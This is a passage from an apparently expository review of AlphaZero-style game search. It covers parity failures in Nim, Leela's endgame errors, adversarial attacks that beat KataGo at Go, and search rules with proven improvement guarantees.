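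The search did recover when the policy was wrong but less certain. In a six-heap position, the four moves with the highest priors all lost, and the top one had a prior of 47.4 per cent. The winning move received 53.7 per cent of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99.1 per cent after 4.2 million.

At the start of the seven-heap game, the network gave all 49 moves similar priors and rated every resulting position as about even. Three moves win. After 4.2 million simulations, two of them had 1.15 and 0.65 per cent of the visits, less than an equal share. (Zhou and Riis list taking 7 from the heap of 9 as the third, but that move loses. The correct move is to take 3.)

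Two control experiments with five heaps tested whether parity caused the mistakes. In the first, lookup tables replaced the network and the training was otherwise the same. The table's policy and value estimates both reached about 80 per cent accuracy. Its policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, but its values were no more accurate, so the controls suggest that the network's difficulty was mainly with the policy. In the second, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

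The lookup table is better evidence that parity is the obstacle, because the game stayed the same. The other game is much simpler than Nim, so learning it quickly could have other causes. Zhou and Riis did not set out to prove that AlphaZero cannot master Nim, and they suggest that a network whose design ignores the order of the heaps might learn better.

A network can represent the rule on a small board. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were calculated directly, without training. It plays three-heap Nim with up to seven counters per heap and never loses from the 448 winning positions.

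Perfect play on larger boards may be harder even to represent. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proved that no network with a fixed number of layers and coarse weights on a fixed scale can play perfectly on boards of every size. The proof does not cover ordinary networks.

The proof suggests showing the network the previous board as well. If every column was even before the opponent moved, the network only has to find what changed and restore the balance. Riis tested this on 20 heaps with a million labelled examples. A network that saw both boards learned to restore the balance, while one that saw only the current board did poorly. Riis did not test the idea in self-play, but Kong and colleagues did, in Chomp. Their program with extra boards matched the oracle on 48.3 per cent of moves on the 9×10 board, worse than plain AlphaZero. On the 10×11 board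 it did about as well, with 46.3 per cent. A single move in Chomp can shorten many rows at once, so comparing two boards does not reveal the right reply.

### Forced wins that Leela misses

Some chess positions also depend on parity. In a zugzwang, for example, the player to move would be better off passing, so the result depends on who runs out of harmless moves first. Zhou and Riis tested a large Leela network from around 2021 on three positions with a forced win, one of them built to imitate a small game of Nim.

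| Position | Prior of the policy's favourite move | Prior of the winning move | When the search found the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in two, with a queen sacrifice | 60.7% | 16.0% | After 15 positions |
| Imitation of Nim | 50.4% | 20.7% | After about 3 positions |
| Checkmate in five, from a game against Stockfish 12 | 35.9% | 16.5% | Not within a million positions |

In the imitation of Nim, the move the policy rates highest loses. The value network gave White an 18 per cent chance of winning after that move and a 90 per cent chance after the right one, so the search corrected the policy almost at once. In the game against Stockfish, the value network rated the two leading moves almost equally, at 64.5 and 63.5 per cent, so it didn't help the search choose between them. A move with a prior of 16.5 per cent gets plenty of visits in a search of a million positions, so the search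 probably went wrong deeper in the tree, as it did in Plaskett's puzzle. According to Zhou and Riis, an alpha-beta program would normally find this checkmate almost instantly.

### Chess endgames

Endgame tablebases list the result with perfect play of every chess position with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017), published in the same month as the AlphaZero preprint, asked how often the trained network and its search would find the true result in these positions.

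In *On the Road to Perfection* (2022, first presented in 2021), Haque, Wei and Müller measured Leela's mistakes against perfect play in endgames with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a slow win was as good as a quick one. They tested a strong network and a weak one from early in the same training run. The table combines their results for six kinds of four-piece endgame, about 20.6 million positions in all.

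| | Mistakes by the bare policy | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Training and search both removed most of the mistakes. But the weak network with 400 simulations still made more than three times as many mistakes as the strong network with no search. In the three-piece endgames, the strong network made no mistakes with 400 simulations.

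More simulations reduced mistakes further. When each side had a king and a pawn, the strong network's policy without search failed to win 0.44 per cent of the won positions. This fell to 0.010 per cent with 400 simulations, 0.0033 per cent with 800 and 0.0015 per cent with 1,600. In endgames with a queen against a rook, search corrected every mistake in positions where the win was close, leaving only some where it was far away. The policy without search was least accurate at distances from the win that few positions share, perhaps because those positions came up less often in training.

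Search sometimes made Leela's choice worse. In one position, a pawn advance wins and a king move only draws. The policy slightly favoured the pawn advance, with a prior of 35.6 per cent against 34.8, but the value network slightly favoured the king move, at 0.146 against 0.105. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move. After about 2,200 simulations, the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on Leela played the pawn advance.

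In another position, the policy and the value network both ranked a drawing move first, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. In a third, the policy ranked a drawing move first but the value network was right, and the search chose the win after a few simulations. A short search therefore tends to follow the value network when the two disagree, which helps if the value network is right and hurts if the policy is. Haque and colleagues do not say how often search turned a correct choice into a mistake.

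These error rates do not carry over to the rest of chess. With four pieces left, a modest search can follow many lines to the end of the game, so its results come partly from the rules of chess instead of the network. The rates also depend on the network. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, repeated the test with a newer version of Leela set to a rating of 2,850. In endgames with a queen on each side, its policy, used without search, made mistakes in 0.96 per cent of positions, compared with 0.15 per cent in the earlier study.

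Sadmine and colleagues also sampled endgames with five pieces. The hardest for Leela was a bishop and knight against a pawn, where its policy failed to win 3.4 per cent of the won positions. Across all the endgames they tested, Leela's policy without search made mistakes in 1.3 per cent of won positions and 1.1 per cent of drawn ones, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 per cent for Stockfish's network without search. In the four cases where they added a search of 400 positions, both programs improved greatly and the difference between them shrank.

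### When the policy and the value disagree

AlphaZero's loss does not force the policy and the value to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied the consequences in tic-tac-toe, where they could check the network's output for every legal position.

The program trained on 500,000 games and quickly learned to play perfectly against an oracle. Its value network was still badly wrong in some positions, mostly ones that rarely or never came up in training. In about 4 per cent of positions, the squared error was above 3, which means the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. In some of these, the policy chose the winning move anyway.

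Search therefore hid the champion program's errors. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that the tic-tac-toe program played considerably worse without search, so its policy was not optimal either.

For larger games, Grupen and colleagues looked for errors by forcing the program to play the move its search ranked lowest. This took it into positions it had avoided in training. In Connect Four, they found 52,768 endgame positions where a program trained on 7.5 million games had a squared value error above 1. That is about 500 times as many training games as Kong and colleagues used, so longer training alone does not remove such errors. The average squared error in these positions was 2.36, but this is not an estimate for typical positions, because Grupen and colleagues kept only those with large errors.

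Grupen and colleagues measured the disagreement by turning the value network's ratings into move probabilities and comparing these with the search's. The measure overstates the problem because the probabilities are proportional to e<sup>*v*</sup>, where *v* is between −1 and +1, so perfect values still give fairly even probabilities. If one of seven moves wins and the others lose, perfect values give the winning move a probability of only 55 per cent. A perfect policy would score a disagreement of 0.59 with these perfect values. Their average for the difficult Connect Four positions was 0.975. The overstatement may also explain why a tic-tac-toe program that started its training games from random positions learned nearly perfect values but still scored high on disagreement.

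The proposed remedy has two parts. In self-play, the program sometimes chooses its move from the value network's ratings instead of the search's visit counts. It also trains on a rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy of each position, choosing the copy whose value differs most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, this cut the share of positions with a squared error above 3 from about 4 per cent to 0.6 per cent. In the difficult Connect Four positions, the average error fell from 2.36 to 1.29.

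### Checks that need no oracle

No oracle exists for chess positions with many pieces, but some pairs of positions must have the same value. If a program rates them differently, at least one of its ratings is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used such pairs to test Leela, with 400 positions per search and ratings on a scale from −1 to +1.

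| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Boards without pawns had the most failures, but Fluri and colleagues generated those positions at random, and they are rare in real games. The recommended-move check used 400,000 positions from a database of games and found a difference of more than 0.5 in roughly 120 of them. In one, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

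The checks apply to ratings after search, so they find errors that 400 simulations did not correct. Using eight times as many simulations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

Failure rates like these give a lower bound on the number of errors, because a program can rate every position in a lost branch at +0.4 and still pass all four checks. Stockfish also failed each of the checks, both with its neural network and with its older handwritten evaluation, so these failures are not limited to AlphaZero's kind of search.

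## How weaker opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Full-sized Go has no oracle, so nobody can count a program's mistakes directly, but researchers can train an opponent to provoke them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their opponent, which loses to amateurs, won 97 per cent of its games with KataGo searching long enough to play far better than any human.

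### Exploitability

A program's exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent gains against it, over and above the minimax value. For a program *p*, this is

$$\mathrm{expl}(p) = \max_q\, u(q,p) - v^*$$

where *u*(*q*, *p*) is the average result of an opponent *q* against *p*, and *v*\* is the minimax value from the opponent's side. A program that plays perfectly has an exploitability of zero. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses the same measure for games with hidden information, such as poker, where an equilibrium strategy takes the place of perfect play.

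Exploitability counts only mistakes that an opponent can force. A champion in Zhou and Riis's sense has zero exploitability even if it misplays thousands of positions, as long as it can always avoid those positions.

A program can be strong against ordinary opponents and still be as exploitable as possible. Suppose a game is a draw with perfect play, and a program plays perfectly except in one position, where it always makes a losing move. An opponent who can force that position wins every game, so the program's exploitability is 1, the highest possible in a drawn game. But if ordinary opponents reach the position once in 10,000 games, the flaw lowers the rating of a program that scores 90 per cent against them by at most about 0.2 Elo points.

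Matches against a perfect player can also fail to reveal the problem, because a perfect player doesn't look for the positions that this particular program misjudges. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) makes this point about Connect Four programs that learn by copying expert games. An opponent may do better by forcing such a program into unfamiliar positions, even with inferior moves, and then playing the winning moves once it makes a mistake.

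Go has too many positions for anyone to calculate the best reply to a program, but any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on its exploitability. If each side plays Black and White equally often, the minimax values of the two colours cancel out, so an opponent that wins a share *w* of the games shows that the program's exploitability is at least 2*w* − 1.

There were reasons to expect a low figure for KataGo. Self-play trains a program to beat its current version, and idealised forms of it provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that strong players in games like Go fall into a consistent order, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C, unlike in rock-paper-scissors.

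### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their opponent, which they call the adversary, in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary started with random parameters and trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, since its purpose was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The adversary's search also differed from AlphaZero's. In self-play, a program can use its own policy network to predict the opponent's moves, because the opponent has the same network. The adversary used its own network on its own turns and picked KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network, which required access to that network's outputs but not its parameters. This method treated KataGo as if it played without search. Simulating KataGo's full search would have been more accurate, but it would have multiplied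 the adversary's computation by the length of that search.

A random network loses every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started with an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once they reached the strongest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

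The first adversary won by making KataGo pass too early. It took one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board. A human would regard those stones as dead, but under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, they stopped KataGo's surrounding territory from counting. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

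This weakness was easy to fix. Wang and colleagues added a rule that KataGo may pass only when passing cannot change the result, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the fixed version, and it exploited a quite different weakness.

### The cyclic trick

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary places a small group of stones, leads KataGo to surround it with a closed ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but does not use them. Once the adversary captures the ring, KataGo has lost too many stones to recover.

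The adversary used 600 simulations per move. The table shows its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing rule. The last column gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, assuming each side played Black and White equally often.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
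| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The last two figures have margins of error of 11 to 12 points, so they don't establish that ten million simulations protect KataGo better than one million. They do show that more search helps somewhat. But the adversary still won most of the games against ten million simulations, which take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

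Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero with a similar method. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90 per cent of its games when the replica did not search and 65 per cent when it used 800 simulations per move. They estimate that the replica with 800 simulations played at least as well as a top-200 professional. It may not have been superhuman, whereas KataGo clearly was.

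Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals. This is the main evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo and is not simply a stronger program. The adversary's win rate stopped improving with more search at about 600 simulations per move.

People can use the trick without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With an advantage that large, a human professional would beat any opponent almost every time. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program ran 100,000 simulations per move.

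Other players have since used the trick against several more programs, including FineArt and Facebook's ELF OpenGo. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are still remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs, and they suggest that the weakness is common to Go programs trained by self-play.

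### Why searching longer does not save KataGo

For most of a typical game against the adversary, KataGo's value network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, too late to save it.

As with ladders, the network makes the same error in nearly every position the search examines, so the search has to follow the surrounding moves almost to the capture to discover the danger. KataGo's search also uses that network to predict both sides' moves. If the network misses the threat, it is unlikely to give the adversary's moves high priors, so the search probably reaches the capture late or not at all. KataGo's defensive moves have the same problem, because they appear to gain nothing when the network rates every move as winning.

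In some games the estimate swings widely before it settles on a loss. Wang and colleagues show a game where this happens between moves 248 and 272, during a fight over a repeated capture (a *ko*). The adversary's estimates for the same game are less extreme and change much more slowly.

They also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Similar channels had changed in a version of KataGo that had been trained on ring positions. The error therefore probably comes from how the network evaluates rings, but these results don't explain how it calculates that evaluation.

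### Added positions

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the trick was under way. The same method had taught KataGo a famous Go problem in 2019. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 simulations per move.

Wang and colleagues then continued the adversary's training against the improved networks, using about half the computation of the first round. The adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way.

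Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks that had more than twice as much of this training. They found a new cyclic adversary that won 65 per cent of its games against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, running 4,096 simulations per move. After the developer added positions from this attack to the training, the researchers trained another adversary, which used larger, more elongated rings. It won 56 per cent of its games against a network from May 2024, even when that network ran 65,536 simulations per move.

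Tseng and colleagues also discovered an attack that does not use rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, planning to capture one stone back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and the delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo's network makes this mistake even though it receives the list of forbidden moves as an input. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations per move, well above the 64 at which they consider KataGo superhuman. It was less effective against longer searches.

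### Repeated attack and defence

A fixed set of positions covers only known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, playing 18 per cent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained until it could beat the improved KataGo or reached its computing limit.

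KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 simulations per move, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the final KataGo, won 42 per cent of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. This adversary used another form of ring, with only a tiny group inside. To a human player, the differences between these rings are minor and each is about equally easy to defend against. KataGo evidently did not learn a general rule for all of them.

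The repeated training did make some attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of games against 512 simulations per move but only 4 per cent against 4,096, and more training did not help it against longer searches. By contrast, the original adversary had learned to beat an undefended KataGo at 4,096 simulations soon after learning to beat it in short searches.

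Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many KataGo could train against. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but nobody has found out how many it would take.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so its basic operations combined information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and that this fails for large groups. A transformer, the design behind modern language models, can relate distant points in a single step. If the developer was right, a transformer might avoid the mistake.

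Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer network only on its own self-play games. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans when it used 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. But a cyclic adversary trained against it won 78 per cent of their games when the program used 65,536 simulations per move. The original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5 per cent when the program used 512.

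The table shows the main results for the three defences. The rates are only roughly comparable, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the transformer program was weaker than KataGo.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
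| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) got better results by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. The mixed network reduced the average squared error on ring positions from 2.58 to 1.07, where the maximum is 4, and an adversary's success rate fell from 70 per cent to 24. But that success rate is for a single adversary, and KataGo had previously learned to stop one adversary and then lost to new ones. An error of 1.07 is also large, about what a network would get by rating every ring position as even.

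### The suspicion of self-play

The transformer result suggests that convolution is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program's games against itself may never contain the rings that would expose its mistake.

The evidence for this is indirect. The programs known to have the weakness all seem to have been trained in similar ways, but they are also all deep neural networks, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could lie in deep learning in general. KataGo also kept losing to new kinds of rings after practising against many others. The network generalised poorly from the positions it had seen, so missing positions cannot be the whole explanation. A direct test would compare two equally strong programs, only one of them trained by self-play alone.

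Training a program against a varied population of opponents might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two ways of doing this on the fighting game Street Fighter. It froze each trained player and trained a new opponent to beat it, as Wang and colleagues had done with KataGo. Population training made the players harder to exploit than training against a fixed computer opponent did, but they remained exploitable. Street Fighter is very different from Go, and these players used no tree search, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same methods would protect KataGo.

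### Go programs in 2026

KataGo now uses transformers too. According to its training site, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support them, and the transformer networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Volunteers' computers began switching to them for self-play in late August. By mid-September the developers thought training problems were still holding the new networks back.

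Nobody seems to have published an attack on these networks, or a test of whether the old attacks still work. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem, and the new networks have had far more training than theirs. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they cannot show whether the new networks are vulnerable. According to the site, this may also inflate the ratings slightly.

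In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points, and had five hours plus 30 seconds a move once that ran out. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points after 299 moves. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on the South Korean agency Yonhap, Shin won the last game by 11.5 points, and had planned to avoid fights and hold safe territory.

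This was a surprise, because strong programs usually win even when they give their opponent a two-stone handicap. According to an interview in Lantz's *go lives*, the Go program FineArt wins roughly 90 per cent of such games against professionals. But those are casual online games with a minute per move, and Shin had far more time and was playing for a large prize.

Shin's wins are evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength, not its exploitability, because even a perfect program would almost certainly lose to perfect play from 17 points behind. The expert who used the cyclic trick had given KataGo nine stones, enough that KataGo would almost certainly win with perfect play, so its loss is evidence of exploitability.

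## Search rules that come with proofs

Since 2020, researchers have proved results about short searches as well as infinitely long ones, mostly by changing parts of AlphaZero's search rule. The usual goal is policy improvement, which means that the search's moves are at least as good, on average, as those the policy network would choose without it. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the search knows the true value of each move it examines, or that its errors average out. Neither assumption held when KataGo misjudged rings of stones. The network's errors stop affecting the search only where it reaches an exact result, such as a checkmate.

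### The objective behind AlphaZero's visit counts

AlphaZero's visits, as mentioned earlier, approximately maximise an objective: the average result minus a penalty for departing from the priors. Grill and colleagues proved this in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. If each move *a* gets a share *y*<sub>*a*</sub> of the visits, the penalty is

$$\lambda_N \sum_a P_a \ln\frac{P_a}{y_a}$$

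Its weight, λ<sub>*N*</sub> = *c*√*N*/(*K* + *N*) for *K* legal moves, approaches zero as the search grows. Every move with a positive prior keeps some share, because a share of zero would make the sum infinite.

The proof rewrites the PUCT score. Let ŷ<sub>*a*</sub> be the move's share of the visits, with one extra visit counted for every move. The score is then *Q*<sub>*a*</sub> + λ<sub>*N*</sub>*P*<sub>*a*</sub>/ŷ<sub>*a*</sub>, which is also the rate at which the objective rises as the move's share grows. Each simulation therefore goes to the move where one more visit helps the objective most. The best shares are

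$$y_a = \frac{\lambda_N\,P_a}{\alpha - Q_a}$$

with α chosen so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B lose (value 0) and C wins (value 1). The table shows how the penalty shrinks if the search has these values.

| Simulations | Weight of the penalty, λ | C's best share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 91% |
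| 800 | 0.045 | 96% |
| 80,000 | 0.010 | 99% |

If the averages stayed fixed during the search, no move's visit share would differ from its best share by more than (*K* − 1)/(*K* + *N*). For a chess position with 35 legal moves, this bound is 0.04 after 800 simulations but 0.40 after 50. Visit counts also lag behind changes in the averages. If the search discovers late that a move wins, the move's average jumps at once, but its visit count is still low.

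Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the visit counts with the exact solution when choosing the move to play, selecting moves inside the tree and training the policy network. They tested this with a scaled-down MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man. With 5 simulations per step, the new version learned faster and reached much higher final scores, and most of the gain came from the better training target. With about 24 or more simulations, the two versions performed similarly.

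The theorem does not protect against errors in the value network. If the network rates a losing move highest, the best shares favour that move, and favour it more as the penalty shrinks.

### How a short search can make the policy worse

The same three moves show how AlphaZero's search can do harm. Suppose the value estimates are exact, so a single visit reveals whether a move wins. The first simulation goes to A, which has the highest prior, the second goes to B, and the third goes to A again, so C is not visited until the fourth.

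| Simulations | Visits to A, B and C | Chance of winning if the program plays in proportion to visits |
|---|---|---|
| None (priors only) | – | 20% |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 2, 1, 7 | 70% |

With two or three simulations, the program never plays the winning move, although its network alone would play it one time in five. Every estimate is correct, but the search never examines that move, so the program gives it zero probability.

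The numbers come from *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022), which uses them to show how a simpler rule fails. That rule examines the most probable moves and plays the best of them. AlphaZero's rule fails on these numbers in the same way.

### Gumbel AlphaZero

Danihelka and colleagues changed how the search chooses moves at the root.

1. For each legal move, the program draws a random number *g*<sub>*a*</sub> from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to ln *P*<sub>*a*</sub>. The move with the highest sum is a random draw from the network's policy. The moves with the *m* highest sums are *m* different random draws.
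2. The program searches only those *m* moves, usually 16, and divides the simulations equally among them.
3. It drops the half with the lowest scores, divides the next batch of simulations among the rest, and repeats until one move is left. It plays that move.

The score in the third step is

$$g_a + \ln P_a + (50 + n_{\max})\,Q_a$$

where *n*<sub>max</sub> is the visit count of the most visited move. The halving method is an older bandit algorithm called sequential halving. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which uses this search to design chemical processes, gives the numbers for 200 simulations.

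| Moves remaining | New simulations for each |
|---|---|
| 16 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 28 |

Each of the last two moves therefore ends with 49 visits. At that point a lead of 0.05 in average result outweighs a prior 140 times as high, so the search chooses between moves almost entirely by their average results.

Sequential Halving suits the root because only the final choice of move matters there. PUCT descends from bandit rules that limit the total reward lost across all plays, which makes sense for a gambler who pays for each play. At the root, a simulation spent on a bad move wastes only computing time.

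#### The guarantee

If the search knows the true value *q* of each move it examines, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q(A)] \ge \sum_a P_a\,q(a)$$

where *A* is the move the search plays. The right-hand side is the average result of playing the network's policy without a search.

The proof compares *A* with *B*\*, the move with the highest *g* + ln *P*. The network's policy would have played *B*\* with the same random numbers, and the search always examines it. If *A* is a different move, it started with a lower sum, so it can only have overtaken *B*\* by having at least as high a value. The argument also works round by round, since any move that stays in when *B*\* drops out has at least as high a value as *B*\*. The search's choice is therefore never worse than the network's, for any draw of the random numbers.

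In the example with two simulations, the search samples C as one of its two moves 49 per cent of the time, and plays it whenever it does. The program therefore wins 49 per cent of the time, while the network wins 20 per cent of the time and AlphaZero's search never wins.

The guarantee fails if the values are wrong. Suppose the value network gives the losing move A a value of 0.4 and the winning move C a value of 0.3. The search then rarely plays C unless A is missing from the sample, which happens about 16 per cent of the time, so it does worse than the network without search. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025), which applies the same search to generating sequences, relies on the guarantee to argue that even a minimal search can improve a policy, but this holds only as far as its value estimates are right.

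#### Training on moves the search skipped

Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the training target. AlphaZero gives unvisited moves a target probability of zero. Gumbel AlphaZero instead estimates a value for them by combining the value network's rating of the position with the results of the visited moves. It then adds the scaled values of all the moves to the logarithms of their priors and converts the sums into probabilities, which serve as the target.

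Suppose the two simulations went to A and B, which both lose, and the value network correctly rates the position at 0.2. The estimate for C is then about 0.07, which after scaling raises C's target from 20 to 88 per cent, although the search never visited C. If the two most likely moves lose and the position is still worth more than a loss, the remaining move must be better than average.

Danihelka and colleagues trained programs on 9×9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while the new version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations, the new version matched or beat the originals in full-sized Go and did about as well in chess. The improvement therefore matters mainly when the search runs few simulations, which is consistent with the proof.

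In exchange, the method gives up the guarantee that a single search finds the best move in the limit. A move outside the sample of 16 gets no simulations, however long the search runs. Over many training games, the random sampling selects different moves, which replaces AlphaZero's root noise without distorting the priors.

### Newer rules

#### Variance-aware priors (December 2025)

PUCT's bonus depends on a move's prior and visit counts but not on how much its results vary. An older bandit rule, UCB-V, also uses this spread, because a machine that always pays about the same needs few plays. Weichart gave this rule a prior by running Grill's argument backwards. The method finds the penalty that produces a given bonus, puts the prior into the penalty and derives the new bonus from it. For the form closest to AlphaZero's, the result is

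$$Q_a + c_1 P_a\,\hat\sigma_a\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a} + c_2 P_a\frac{\ln N}{1+n_a}$$

where σ̂<sub>*a*</sub> is the standard deviation of the move's results so far. The change takes three extra lines of code. The new rules matched or outperformed their counterparts without variance on several benchmarks, at no extra computing cost.

Weichart proves that the rule fits an objective but gives no bound on the search's error. The spread of the results also measures their noise, not their bias. If the value network rates every position after a winning move as lost, the results hardly vary, so the first bonus nearly vanishes and the search returns to the move less often. The second bonus still grows without limit, so the search eventually returns to the move.

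#### Optimized posterior policies (January 2026)

In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard used Grill's exact solution at every position in the tree. At each position, their search, RMCTS, uses one simulation for the network evaluation and divides the rest among the moves in proportion to their priors, rather than choosing simulations one at a time. It then works back from the leaves, computing the best share for each move at each position and using these shares to average the values below.

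Averaging by priors alone would lead to the wrong choice in the paper's example, where a player can stop for a reward of 1 or continue to a second choice between −3 and 2. With equal priors, continuing is valued at −0.5. With 1,003 simulations, RMCTS gives the −3 option a weight of 0.4 per cent, values continuing at 1.98 and chooses to continue with probability 98.4 per cent.

Because the priors alone determine the shape of the tree, the graphics processor can evaluate all the positions at one depth together. An Othello search of 2,048 simulations from one position took RMCTS 14 milliseconds and AlphaZero's search 790 milliseconds. When searching 64 positions at once, as in self-play, RMCTS was 3 to 7 times faster. In Connect Four, Othello and Dots and Boxes, networks trained with RMCTS matched those from AlphaZero-style training in about a third of the time.

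The convergence argument is simpler than AlphaZero's. If every prior is above zero, every line of a finite game gets a fixed share of the simulations, so its visit count grows without limit while the penalty fades. A plan that needs two moves with priors of 0.01 each gets its first visit after about 10,000 simulations, compared with about 60 million for PUCT in the earlier example. RMCTS would also avoid the worst of the D-chain, needing about 10<sup>10</sup> simulations where AlphaZero's rule with equal priors needs at least 10<sup>77</sup>.

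The drawback is that the search cannot concentrate on moves it finds to be good. A move with a prior of 0.9 gets 90 per cent of the simulations even if the first few refute it, and a promising move with a prior of 0.01 gets only 8 out of 800. In a search of ordinary length, nearly all the values still come from the network.

#### Particle MCTS (May 2026)

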